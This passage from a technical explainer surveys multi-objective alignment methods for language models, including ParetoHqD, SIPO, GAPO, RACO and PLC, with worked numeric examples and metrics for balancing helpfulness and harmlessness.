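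Step 3 is necessary because a single front contains very few pairs. Suppose the two scores are independent and the pairs are sorted from most to least harmless. The tenth pair is on the front only if it is the most helpful of the first ten, which has a probability of 1/10. The same reasoning applies to every position, so the first front of 160,000 pairs contains on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/160,000, or about 13 pairs. The front would be larger if the two aims conflicted, but the method has to fill 11 training sets.

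Steps 6 and 7 reduce the risk that a model memorises its 100 examples. Each model takes its new answers from the source that matches its largest weight. A model with weights of (0.6, 0.4) therefore uses answers from the harmlessness-only model, although its weights are closer to an even balance. Sharing three sources among all 11 models saves computation but may create a jump between neighbouring preferences.

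The method also compares responses to different prompts, although human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. A good answer about boiling an egg may score high on both aims because the question is easy, and the model learns little from it about the hunting question. *DEFT* (2026), another method for selecting fine-tuning data, takes the best 5% by its own measure from each of HH-RLHF's four subsets. Such a quota would stop easy questions from one subset filling the whole selection, but they could still fill that subset's share.

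### The geometry of a preference direction

The ray starts at the ideal point, which combines the highest score in the dataset on each aim. It passes through a compromise point W, whose score on aim i is

Wᵢ = rᵢ(min) + wᵢ × (rᵢ(max) − rᵢ(min)).

If both scores range from 0 to 1, W equals the weights. For weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the ray starts at (1, 1) and passes through (0.8, 0.2). The table compares four invented samples.

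| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Weighted sum | Distance from the ray |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.84 | 0 |
| (1.0, 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| (0.95, 0.65) | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0 |

The first two samples tie under the weighted sum, but the first lies exactly on the ray. To check, note that it falls 0.1 short of the ideal on harmlessness and 0.4 short on helpfulness, and W falls short by 0.2 and 0.8. Both have the ratio 1 to 4. (Gu and colleagues write that the scores themselves keep a fixed ratio along a ray, but it is the shortfalls that do.) The second sample has no shortfall on harmlessness and 0.8 on helpfulness. Its distance from the ray is

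0.8 × 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.19.

The last two rows show that a sample's distance from the ray does not measure its quality. The sample at (0.8, 0.2) is on the ray but much worse than (0.9, 0.6), so a developer has to remove poor samples before measuring distances. The sample at (0.95, 0.65) is better than (0.9, 0.6) on both aims but farther from the ray. Since the collection includes several fronts, the method can rank a dominated sample above the one that dominates it, though a selection of 100 samples would often include both.

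With two aims, the ray meets a continuous front at the point that Tchebycheff scalarization selects, because the two weighted shortfalls are equal everywhere on the ray. At (0.9, 0.6), for example, they are 0.8 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.4, which are both 0.08. Directions can therefore reach a dent in the front. In the hunting example, at equal weights, the short cautious list at (0.4, 0.4) lies on the ray, while the refusal and the full list, which a model could mix to get balanced averages, are each 0.71 away from it.

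The formula for W is one possible choice. Gu and colleagues require only that an aim with a larger weight tends to have a smaller shortfall, and they note that multiplying the weights by 0.7 in the formula would also satisfy this. The ray for (0.8, 0.2) would then pass through (0.56, 0.14), and helpfulness would fall short by about twice as much as harmlessness instead of four times as much.

### Reward scales and outliers

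The published formulas for ParetoHqD use raw reward scores, and Gu and colleagues describe no normalisation before they measure distances. With two aims, this does not affect which samples are chosen, though in most selection methods it would favour the aim with the wider range of scores. Multiplying every harmlessness score by ten moves the ray along with the samples and changes every distance to it by the same factor, so the nearest 100 samples stay the same.

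With three aims, the scale of the scores does affect which sample is closer to the ray. If a user weights three aims equally, and samples P and Q score (0.6, 0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.55), P is closer, at a distance of 0.16 compared with 0.20. Multiplying the first aim's scores by ten makes Q closer, at 0.25 compared with 0.28. Scaling each aim's scores to run from 0 to 1 before measuring distances would remove this dependence.

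Outliers are a problem with any number of aims. In the published version of the paper, Gu and colleagues define the ideal point by the highest reward on each aim in the dataset, so a single extreme score can move it. Suppose that helpfulness scores run from 0 to 1, except for one mistaken score of 2. The ideal point for (harmlessness, helpfulness) moves to (1, 2), and the ray for weights of (0.8, 0.2) now passes through (0.825, 0.6) instead of (0.9, 0.6). The method will therefore pick less harmless examples, even though the user gave harmlessness 80% of the weight. Min–max scaling wouldn't help, because it uses the same extreme scores.

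Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty setting target scores. They standardised each reward, drew 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and used the highest and lowest, usually about 4 and −4, instead of the dataset's own extremes. A developer using ParetoHqD could do something similar, or set the ideal point at a high percentile and exclude samples beyond it.

Excluding them matters because a sample with a mistakenly high score also tends to land on the first front and enter the training data. Smaller errors have the same effect on average. If half the variation in a reward score comes from error, and both the error and the true quality follow bell curves, a response that scores three points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. With only 100 examples, a developer can read them all before training.

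### Results on HH-RLHF

Gu and colleagues compared ParetoHqD with five other methods, all based on Llama-2 7B. They generated responses of up to 128 tokens to 2,000 test prompts and scored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | Hypervolume | GPU hours | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 0.3777 | 2,272.84 | 35.39% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.3605 | 923.68 | 31.29% |
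| MOD | 0.3545 | 923.68 | 49.71% |
| MODPO | 0.5074 | 514.19 | 13.99% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.6325 | 132.47 | 41.88% |
| ParetoHqD | 0.7526 | 55.87 | 7.03% |

ParetoHqD had the highest hypervolume and used 42% as many GPU hours as Rewards-in-Context. MORLHF and MODPO covered only five sets of weights, compared with 11 for the other methods, which puts them at a disadvantage on hypervolume. ParetoHqD also achieved the best Pareto front on the Reddit summaries and did well when humour was added as a third objective.

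The same reward models selected ParetoHqD's training data and scored the test responses, so ParetoHqD would benefit from any quirk in those models at both stages. Lee and colleagues found that the front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed when they rescored its responses with other reward models, and ParetoHqD needs the same test. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), a later comparison on HH-RLHF, includes Rewards-in-Context among its baselines but not ParetoHqD, so it doesn't show whether ParetoHqD's results would hold under other reward models.

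### What language collapse measures

The last column of the table counts responses with broken language, which Gu and colleagues call collapsed: those with fewer than five words, or with a phrase of up to four words that appears more than three times. One prompt asked for help with a plan to extort money from a company executive. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the MORLHF model replied by repeating "What?" a dozen times, while ParetoHqD called the plan terrible and suggested other resources.

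The collapse rate is a crude measure because it counts a correct one-word answer as collapsed but misses fluent responses that are irrelevant. In one conversation, the user asked for pranks with a pen and complained that some of the suggestions didn't involve one. At equal weights, Rewards-in-Context suggested filling a pen with water, among other ideas, before it began to repeat itself. ParetoHqD suggested hiding money around the house, which has nothing to do with pens. A developer who uses the collapse rate should also check whether the responses answer the question.

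### What reduces language collapse

Gu and colleagues blame collapse on the conflicting examples that linear scalarization groups together. They tested this with models that completed only the first stage of training.

| Training data | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|
| None (the original Llama-2 7B) | 18.63% |
| The whole dataset | 35.74% |
| The 100 examples with the highest weighted sum | 6.74% |
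| 100 examples selected by direction | 6.11% |

Switching from the whole dataset to 100 examples chosen by weighted sum reduced collapse by 29 percentage points. Using directions to choose the examples instead reduced it by another 0.6 points, a difference so small that repeating the training might reverse it. Selecting a small set by weighted sum therefore accounts for about 98% of the improvement.

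The 35.74% result for the whole dataset shows that fine-tuning on all of HH-RLHF harms fluency, whatever the weights. Gu and colleagues treat it as evidence against scalarization because they ranked that data by weighted sum too, but the ranking selected nothing, since they kept every example.

This may also explain the high collapse rates of other methods. MORLHF starts from a model fine-tuned on the dataset, and its collapse rate of 35.39% is almost the same as that model's. Rewarded Soups usually starts from such a model too, and its rate is slightly lower. Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum may have failed to repair damage that was already there. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Reddit summaries, where fine-tuning made the model less faithful to the posts and neither MORLHF nor Rewarded Soups fully recovered. Rewards-in-Context trains on target scores rather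 than weighted sums, so its collapse rate of 41.88% must have another cause, and its use of the whole dataset is an obvious candidate.

The ablation doesn't show whether the 100 examples helped because they were good or because there were so few of them. A model has less opportunity to learn unwanted behavior in a short training run on a small set. Training on 100 random examples for the same number of steps would separate these explanations and take about half a GPU hour for each set of weights. The second stage of ParetoHqD improves the Pareto front but doesn't seem to reduce collapse further, since the full method's collapse rate is 7.03%.

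*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) also supports using less data. It selected the 10% of prompts on which preferences between possible responses varied most. DPO on those prompts scored 30.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.8% for DPO on all the human-labelled data. The model trained on all the data peaked at 29.1%, after about 64% of the data. The selection method also worked better than choosing prompts by their reward gap in tests on HH-RLHF with three reward models.

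That study selected informative prompts, whereas ParetoHqD selects high-scoring responses. These criteria can favor different data. For example, if every response to a question is excellent, the question provides good examples for ParetoHqD but no useful comparisons for DPO. Both studies found that training on a well-chosen part of a dataset can work better than training on all of it, but neither result depends on representing preferences as directions.

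### What directions add

Selecting examples by direction covers the trade-offs better than selecting them by weighted sum. Gu and colleagues plotted the 100 examples that each rule selected for weights of (0.3, 0.7). Those chosen by weighted sum were scattered across different balances of harmlessness and helpfulness, while those chosen by direction lay close together. An example that is excellent on both aims has a high weighted sum under almost any weights, so it enters many of the training sets. The sets therefore overlap, and the models trained on them behave alike.

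Choosing pairs by direction also produces some overlap, since eleven sets of 100 drawn from about 550 pairs use each pair twice on average. Still, the models trained with directions covered a wider range of trade-offs on the original HH-RLHF data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the directions, because those models also benefited from the Pareto filter. Applying the filter and then choosing by weighted sum would show how much each part contributes.

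A second experiment used a dataset with a concave front. As the geometry predicts, the weighted sum selected no examples from the dent, while directions selected some. However, Gu and colleagues chose a subset of HH-RLHF to produce this concave front, and the front of the full dataset was convex. The result is therefore not evidence that developers will encounter a dent in practice.

### More preferences and more aims

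ParetoHqD produces a separate model for every set of weights. Adding a preference needs little compute, because fine-tuning on 100 examples takes about 0.56 GPU hours and the generated answers can be reused. Storage is a bigger problem, and in the preprint Gu and colleagues list the number of models as a limitation. They trained with LoRA, so a developer could store one base model and a small adapter for each set of weights. But a user whose weights fall between those of two models still has to use the nearest one or wait for another training run.

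Adding aims increases the computation required. For three sources, generating new answers took 47 GPU hours, about 84% of ParetoHqD's computation. The method needs one source for each aim and one for an even balance of them, so ten aims would require 11 sources and, at the same rate, about 171 GPU hours. The Pareto filter also becomes less selective as aims are added. If scores are independent, the first front of 160,000 pairs grows from about 13 pairs with two aims to about 80 with three, because the third aim gives each pair another way to avoid being dominated.

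As the number of aims grows, the directions also become less sensitive to the weights. Along a ray, the shortfall on each aim is proportional to one minus its weight. If a user with ten equally weighted aims raises one weight from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers the others equally, that aim has more than twice the weight of any other, but its shortfall on the ray is only 12% smaller. Gu and colleagues tested at most three aims, where this effect is much weaker. A developer with many aims could instead make the shortfalls inversely proportional to the weights, which would keep the connection with Tchebycheff scalarization.

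## Handling examples and updates on which the aims conflict

Selecting high-scoring responses doesn't resolve pairs in which response A is better on one aim and response B is better on another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that the more helpful response is the less harmless one in 53.8% of the pairs in BeaverTails. In HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for several qualities, the share of conflicting pairs rose from 11.9% with three aims to 17.9% with five. A developer can change these pairs, or keep them and change how the model updates on them.

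### What a conflicting pair teaches

The simplest way to apply DPO to several aims is to calculate its loss for each aim and take a weighted sum. For a pair of responses, let d be the lead that training has given A over B:

d = β [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))].

It starts at zero. If the aim that prefers A has weight w and the aim that prefers B has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is

−w log σ(d) − (1 − w) log σ(−d).

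The first term pushes d up and the second pushes it down. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − w, so the two terms balance when σ(d) = w. At equal weights they balance at d = 0, and training on the pair keeps the model where it started. If the aim that prefers A has 80% of the weight, they balance at d = ln 4, or about 1.39.

When both aims prefer A, the loss is −log σ(d) for any weights, and minimizing it always increases d. Pairs on which the aims agree therefore teach the model which responses are better, but the weighted loss depends on the user's trade-off only for pairs on which the aims conflict.

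### Varying the share of conflicting pairs

To measure the harm from conflicts, Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness for BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity for HelpSteer. They trained Alpaca-7B on each set with MODPO and with DPO soups (Rewarded Soups that average DPO experts). They also repeated the BeaverTails test of DPO soups on LLaMA-2-7B.

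For both methods and both datasets, the Pareto front moved down as the share of conflicting pairs rose. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, it came close to the performance of the model before alignment. No expert in a soup is trained on contradictory labels, so the harm to soups probably comes from averaging the experts, because they learn opposite preferences from each conflicting pair and these cancel out.

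Removing conflicts also had a drawback, which was that the fronts generally became narrower, so changing the weights had less effect on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that the data had become less versatile, but DPO soups have a more direct explanation. If two aims agree on every pair, both experts learn from identical data, and averaging two nearly identical models gives nearly the same result at any weights.

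### Keeping only the pairs on which the aims agree

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, call a pair of responses reward-consistent if the preferred one scores higher on every aim. They found that in 40% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset meant to improve helpfulness, the preferred response scored no higher than the other on harmlessness.

They tested the effect by taking a model already trained for harmlessness and training it further for helpfulness on different parts of a dataset.

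| Training data | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the harmless model) | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

Training on only the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but raised helpfulness by just 7 points, about a fifth of the gain from the full dataset. Xu and colleagues point out that filtering leaves less data, but that can't fully explain the smaller gain, because training on only the inconsistent pairs raised helpfulness more than training on the full dataset did. Much of the training signal for helpfulness seems to come from the pairs where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

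The filter therefore suits a developer who wants to add an aim without damaging an earlier one and can accept a small gain. It is a poor choice for a model that must offer a range of trade-offs.

### Replacing conflicting pairs with better ones

Instead of discarding a conflicting pair, a developer can look for a third response that beats both A and B on every aim. For a question about hunting, that might be a list of animals with advice on licences, set against a flat refusal and a careless list. SIPO, the method of Li and colleagues, has the model write these responses itself:

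1. Train one DPO expert per aim on the original data, including the conflicting pairs.
2. For each conflicting pair, generate responses under several sets of weights by combining the experts with MOD.
3. Have the mixed model review each response from the point of view of each aim, then revise it.
4. Keep a response only if the experts, and averaged versions of them, all score it above both A and B. If several pass, take the one with the highest average score.
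5. Train every expert to prefer the new response to A and to B.

The first step preserves the range of trade-offs, because the experts still learn from the conflicts. The last step moves all the experts in the same direction.

SIPO achieved a better front than MODPO, DPO soups, the weighted DPO loss and MOD on both datasets. On BeaverTails, Li and colleagues report average gains across the comparisons of 2.1 in the helpfulness reward and 3.0 in the harmlessness reward. Removing the filter in step 4 hurt performance more than removing the revision in step 3. SIPO didn't improve results when they applied it to pairs that didn't conflict, which supports their view that it works by resolving conflicts.

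However, the new responses did not always meet the definition set for them. On BeaverTails, separate reward models scored them much higher on harmlessness than the originals, but 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the responses that the helpfulness labels preferred. The filter relies on the experts' estimates, which evidently let some weaker responses through. A developer could score the candidates with independent reward models before training on them.

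Xu and colleagues use a looser requirement. They sample several responses to each prompt, add the original two, and look for pairs in which one response beats the other on every aim. From these they choose the pair with the largest gap on the aim they are currently training. More prompts should yield a usable pair because neither response has to beat both originals. Compared with training on the original data, training on these pairs raised the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate by 13.37% on average. Some conflicts will remain with either method, because for some prompts, such as a request for a weapon design, there may be no response that the reward model would rate both safer and more helpful.

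### One gradient per aim

The other approach changes the update instead of the data. An aim's gradient is the direction in parameter space that improves the aim fastest. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients for two aims are g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). For a small step, the change in an aim is proportional to the dot product of the step and that aim's gradient.

The sum of the gradients is (3, 1). Its dot product with g₁ is 12 and with g₂ is −2, so the update improves the first aim and harms the second. Other steps, such as (0.1, 1), improve both.

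The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), published in 2012, looks for a step that improves every aim by taking the shortest weighted average of the gradients. For g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), with weight α on g₁, the average is (5α − 1, 1 − α), which is shortest at α = 3/13. The update is then about (0.15, 0.77). Its dot product with each gradient is about 0.62, so a small step improves both aims about equally. If the shortest average is zero, no small step improves every aim, and the current point is called Pareto-critical. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-critical, but a Pareto-critical point may not be Pareto-optimal.

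On a single conflicting pair, the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so any step that helps one aim harms the other. MGDA and similar methods can therefore help only across a batch, where the model may have favoured one aim too much on some prompts and too little on others.

### Why plain MGDA is not enough

Li and colleagues, who developed gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), point out that MGDA's formula doesn't include preference weights, so a user who puts 90% on the first aim gets the same update as one who puts 10% on it.

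MGDA also favours aims with small gradients. If g₂ in the example shrinks to (−0.1, 0.1), MGDA gives it 97.5% of the weight, and progress on the first aim falls from 0.62 to about 0.01. A gradient may be small because the aim is almost fully achieved, and that aim then slows progress on one that still needs work. It may also be small because the aim's reward is on a small numerical scale.

GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before looking for the shortest average. Progress on each aim is then proportional to its gradient's length raised to the same power. The table gives the results for the original example. Because the updates differ in length, only the ratio of the two gains can be compared between them.

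| Method | Update | Gain on aim 1 | Gain on aim 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.59 | 0.21 | 2.8 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.08, 0.12) | 0.31 | 0.04 | 8 |

At p = 1, multiplying a reward by ten no longer changes the update, because the division cancels the factor of ten. At p = 2, an aim has more influence on the update if its units produce larger scores, so a developer would first have to put the rewards on a common scale.

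With two aims and p = 1, the normalised gradients both have length one, so their shortest weighted average always gives them equal weight. GAPO is then an even sum of the two. P-GAPO, the version for user preferences, replaces the even weights with the user's own and no longer guarantees that every aim improves. In the example, any user who puts more than 59% of the weight on the first aim gets updates that harm the second.

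### GAPO's results

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives average scores on the test prompts, computed with the reward models used in training.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
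| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both aims, which supports the point about small gradients. Safe RLHF barely changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the required level of safety, so training soon stopped giving harmlessness much weight.

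P-GAPO's comparison with MORLHF is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to calculate separate gradients. P-GAPO did better when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but MORLHF's weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. That weighted sum adds the two rewards without first dividing each by its spread, so part of P-GAPO's lead may come from correcting the scale.

### RACO and its clipping rule

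RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, starts from the user's weights and corrects the weighted update only a little. It uses a DPO loss for each aim and needs no reward models. Each step works as follows:

1. Calculate one gradient per aim and their weighted sum, g₀, using the user's weights wᵢ.
2. Find the correction that most improves the worst-off aim, with its length limited to c times the length of g₀. The correction is a mixture of the gradients with proportions pᵢ.
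3. Replace each pᵢ with the smaller of pᵢ and wᵢ.
4. Rescale the new mixture to the length allowed in step 2, add it to g₀ and update the model.

Without step 3, the procedure is conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method, adapted to user weights. In the example with g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), equal weights and c = 0.5, the correction changes the update from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.94, 1.06), which improves both aims. With 80% of the weight on the first aim, the corrected update still harms the second, though its dot product with g₂ rises from −2.8 to −0.7. RACO therefore reduces conflict but does not guarantee that every update improves every aim.

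Clipping changes nothing here, because the correction consists entirely of g₂ and shrinking its proportion doesn't change the direction. Clipping matters when the correction mixes several gradients. In an example from the paper, the user gives the first aim a weight of 0.05, but CAGrad gives it 69% of the correction, so the correction points partly against the weighted update. Clipping changes the proportions from (0.69, 0.31) to (0.05, 0.31), and the correction then points in almost the same direction as the weighted update.

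The table shows the losses in that example after 100 steps, where lower is better.

| Method | Aim 1 (weight 0.05) | Aim 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The plain weighted sum ends with the lowest weighted loss, as expected, because it minimizes that loss directly. RACO's weighted loss is only slightly higher, and it protects the minor aim better.

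### What RACO guarantees

The main theorem covers a small enough fixed step size and any c from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Any point that training converges to is Pareto-critical, and it is also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that the weighted gradient there is zero. After T steps, the smallest squared length of that gradient so far is at most

2 × (initial weighted loss) / (step size × (1 − c²) × T).

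A larger c loosens the bound. At c = 0.8 it is about 2.8 times as large as with no correction.

The theorem also implies that RACO can converge only to points where training on the weighted loss could also converge. The loss in the two-prompt example has a single minimum, so all three methods would eventually reach the same point. A large network's loss has many critical points, and training stops long before it reaches one exactly, so the path can affect the result. But the theorem gives no reason to expect RACO to reach trade-offs that a weighted loss cannot.

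A second theorem shows that, with two aims, clipping guarantees at least as large a fall in the weighted loss per step as CAGrad does. The theorem does not compare RACO with the plain weighted loss. Both proofs assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

### RACO's results

The experiments compared RACO with the weighted DPO loss and with AMoPO, which adjusts the weighting of the losses during training. On Reddit summaries, the aims were quality and brevity, which conflicted on 60% of 92,858 pairs. With unequal weights, weighted DPO and AMoPO generally improved the favoured aim at the expense of the other. RACO improved both, and its Pareto fronts lay outside theirs on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

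GPT-5.1 compared the responses on BeaverTails, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO's win rate against the two methods on four models ranged from 53% to 77% when helpfulness had 80% of the weight. At equal weights it ranged from 47% to 71%, and was below half in three of the eight pairings of method and model. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 83 prompts, so a gap of three or four points means little.

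In one example with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, a user announced a plan to break an annoying person's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model called it a great plan. The model trained on the weighted loss advised against acting alone but then suggested that the other person might be new to bike maintenance. RACO's model told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person.

Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, where CAGrad tends to overcorrect. The best value of c varied from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction models to 0.8 for the base models, so developers will probably need to tune it.

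### Accepting temporary losses

*Beyond Compromise* objects to protecting every aim at every step. A model may be stuck at a mediocre compromise when it could reach a better one only by letting one aim get worse for a while. MGDA stops when no small step improves every aim, so it would never reach the better compromise.

The paper's method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), works on advantages rather than gradients. A value model with one output per aim estimates a separate advantage for each aim at every token. If a token has a negative advantage on one aim but the others gain by S overall, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

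2 / (1 + e^(S/τ)).

The factor is 1 when S is zero and approaches zero as S grows. The temperature τ sets how quickly it falls. PLC then takes the weighted sum and updates the model with PPO.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 on helpfulness and −1.5 on harmlessness. An equal-weight sum is −0.25, which discourages the token. With τ = 0.05, PLC reduces the harmlessness term to almost zero, and the total becomes 0.5. With two aims, S doesn't depend on the user's weights, so even if harmlessness had 90% of the weight, the total would be about 0.1 and training would still encourage the token. PLC is therefore risky where one aim is a firm safety requirement.

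The convergence proof assumes that the possible gain to the other aims fades as training settles. This is doubtful when aims truly conflict, because at every real trade-off some step helps one aim by harming another. The paper's definition of a trap would also include these trade-offs. The paper acknowledges that the leniency might stay active for long periods and proposes reducing it on a schedule.

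DeepSeek-V3.2 judged Llama-3.1-8B models trained on HH-RLHF for an even balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. PLC still did better than the other methods, averaging 7.49 across the two aims, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, 6.49 for Rewards-in-Context and 6.18 for Rewarded Soups. But a model trained for a single aim averaged 7.13, more than GAPO, so this test doesn't separate good compromises from one-sided models very well.

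The test of τ also raises doubts about whether leniency is responsible for the gains. If it were, the total score should change fairly smoothly with τ. For humour and helpfulness, however, the two scores add up to 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 2.52 at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. Jumps this large suggest that results vary a good deal between runs.

### Whether separate gradients are worth the cost

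Methods that compare gradients need one backward pass per aim, and they may have to hold all the gradients in memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, every extra gradient takes 14 GB. Working out how to mix the gradients takes little computation, and with two aims RACO only has to solve a quadratic equation. PLC avoids the extra gradients because it combines the advantages before computing a gradient.

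GAPO saves memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer. The guarantee of common improvement then holds for that layer but not necessarily for the whole model. Training a small LoRA adapter also saves memory, since each gradient covers only the added parameters.

A weighted sum is the natural baseline, and there is some evidence that each method improves on it. P-GAPO did better than the weighted sum at balanced weights but worse at uneven ones. PLC without its leniency is close to a weighted sum, and its rewards levelled off lower than those of the full method. RACO's comparison is the most informative because the DPO losses for different aims have the same form, so they differ less in scale than raw rewards do. This makes it harder to attribute RACO's advantage to mismatched scales.

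A developer using reinforcement learning should first normalise the rewards and train with a weighted sum, which needs only one backward pass. If a minor aim still gets worse, the developer can check whether conflict is a likely cause by computing the dot product of the aims' gradients on a few batches. If the dot products are mostly positive, the cause is probably something else, such as a poor reward model, which a conflict-averse update wouldn't fix.

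## Testing whether the trained model is balanced

A model can offer good trade-offs and still not give users the one they requested. A test for balance therefore has to measure both the quality of the available trade-offs and whether users get the one they requested, but published comparisons mostly measure quality.

### A test procedure

A developer can test a model that accepts preference weights as follows:

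1. Choose the weights. For two aims, Lee and colleagues used 11 pairs from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For three aims, they used 13 sets covering the corners, edges and interior of the range.
2. Set aside prompts that training never used. Gu and colleagues used 2,000. Keep risky requests separate from ordinary ones, because a refusal is often right for the first kind and rarely right for the second.
3. Generate a response to every prompt at every set of weights, and score each response on every aim.
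4. Average the scores at each set of weights, plot the averages and label every point with its weights.
5. Check that each change in the weights moved the scores the right way.
6. Read some responses at each set of weights.
7. Repeat the test on models trained with different random seeds.

The choice of weights limits what the test can find. For three aims, Gu and colleagues used 11 sets of weights, including those that put all the weight on one aim but none that split it between only two. They therefore didn't test the preferences of a user who wants humour and helpfulness equally and gives harmlessness no weight.

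Random seeds matter because differences between methods can be small. On BeaverTails, with humour and helpfulness as the objectives, Rewards-in-Context beat Panacea by less than 0.1 in hypervolume, but its standard deviation over five runs was 0.49, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a whole front in one number. With two objectives, each outcome defines a rectangle between itself and a reference point, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together.

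Suppose a model averages (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9) on harmlessness and helpfulness at three sets of weights. Measured from (0, 0), the covered area splits into three vertical strips:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54.

Without the middle outcome, the area is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is 0.09 less than with it. This difference is the middle outcome's hypervolume contribution, a quantity that *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) defines for any outcome. An outcome that another one dominates has a contribution of zero.

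The result depends heavily on the reference point.

| Reference point | Only (0.6, 0.6) | Only (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 2.56 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

With a reference point of (0, 0), the two extreme outcomes have a larger hypervolume than the balanced one, but with a reference point of (0.3, 0.3) their hypervolume is zero. *APEX* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, uses the base model's scores as the reference point in one comparison, so that the hypervolume measures the gain from training. Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the lowest score any method received on each aim and subtracting a tenth of the range. Under their rule, adding one very bad method to a comparison changes every other method's hypervolume and can change how those methods rank.

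Normalisation can also change the hypervolume ranking. For example, replacing scores with their ranks can change it by stretching some gaps between scores and shrinking others. Multiplying every harmlessness score by ten does not change the ranking, as long as the reference point is scaled with the scores, because every hypervolume is also multiplied by ten.

*GraphAllocBench* points out that hypervolumes also can't be compared across different numbers of aims. A model that averages 0.9 on every aim has a hypervolume of 0.81 with two aims and 0.73 with three. In its simpler problems, the benchmark divides by the best possible hypervolume to correct for this, but nobody knows that figure for a language model.

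### What hypervolume misses

Suppose a software error reverses the weights, so that users who ask for harmlessness get (0.3, 0.9) and users who ask for helpfulness get (0.9, 0.3). The hypervolume is still 0.54, because it doesn't depend on which users received which outcome.

Lee and colleagues add three measures that do take the requested weights into account. All three start from the weighted score for each set of weights w, s(w) = w · J(w), where J(w) is the list of average scores the model achieves when asked for w.

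- The inner product is the average of s(w) over all the weights tested. *UniARM* (2026) uses a similar measure under the name mean inner product.
- The minimum scalarized return is the lowest s(w), which belongs to the user whom the model serves worst.
- The preference gap is the highest s(w) minus the lowest.

The table compares four invented models at weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The first is the model above and the second has its weights reversed. The third gives everyone (0.6, 0.6), and the fourth gives users who ask for helpfulness a poor (0.3, 0.4).

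| Model | Hypervolume | Inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Weights reversed | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ignores the weights | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Neglects helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The inner product is enough to detect the reversed weights, but detecting the neglected users requires the minimum return. Averaging obscures their low returns, so the fourth model has a higher inner product than the third.

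The preference gap is the least reliable of these measures. The model that ignores its users gets a perfect score on it, a weakness that Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't detect the reversal. A gap also isn't necessarily a fault. In the correct model, the balanced user's score is lower only because no outcome scores 0.9 on both aims.

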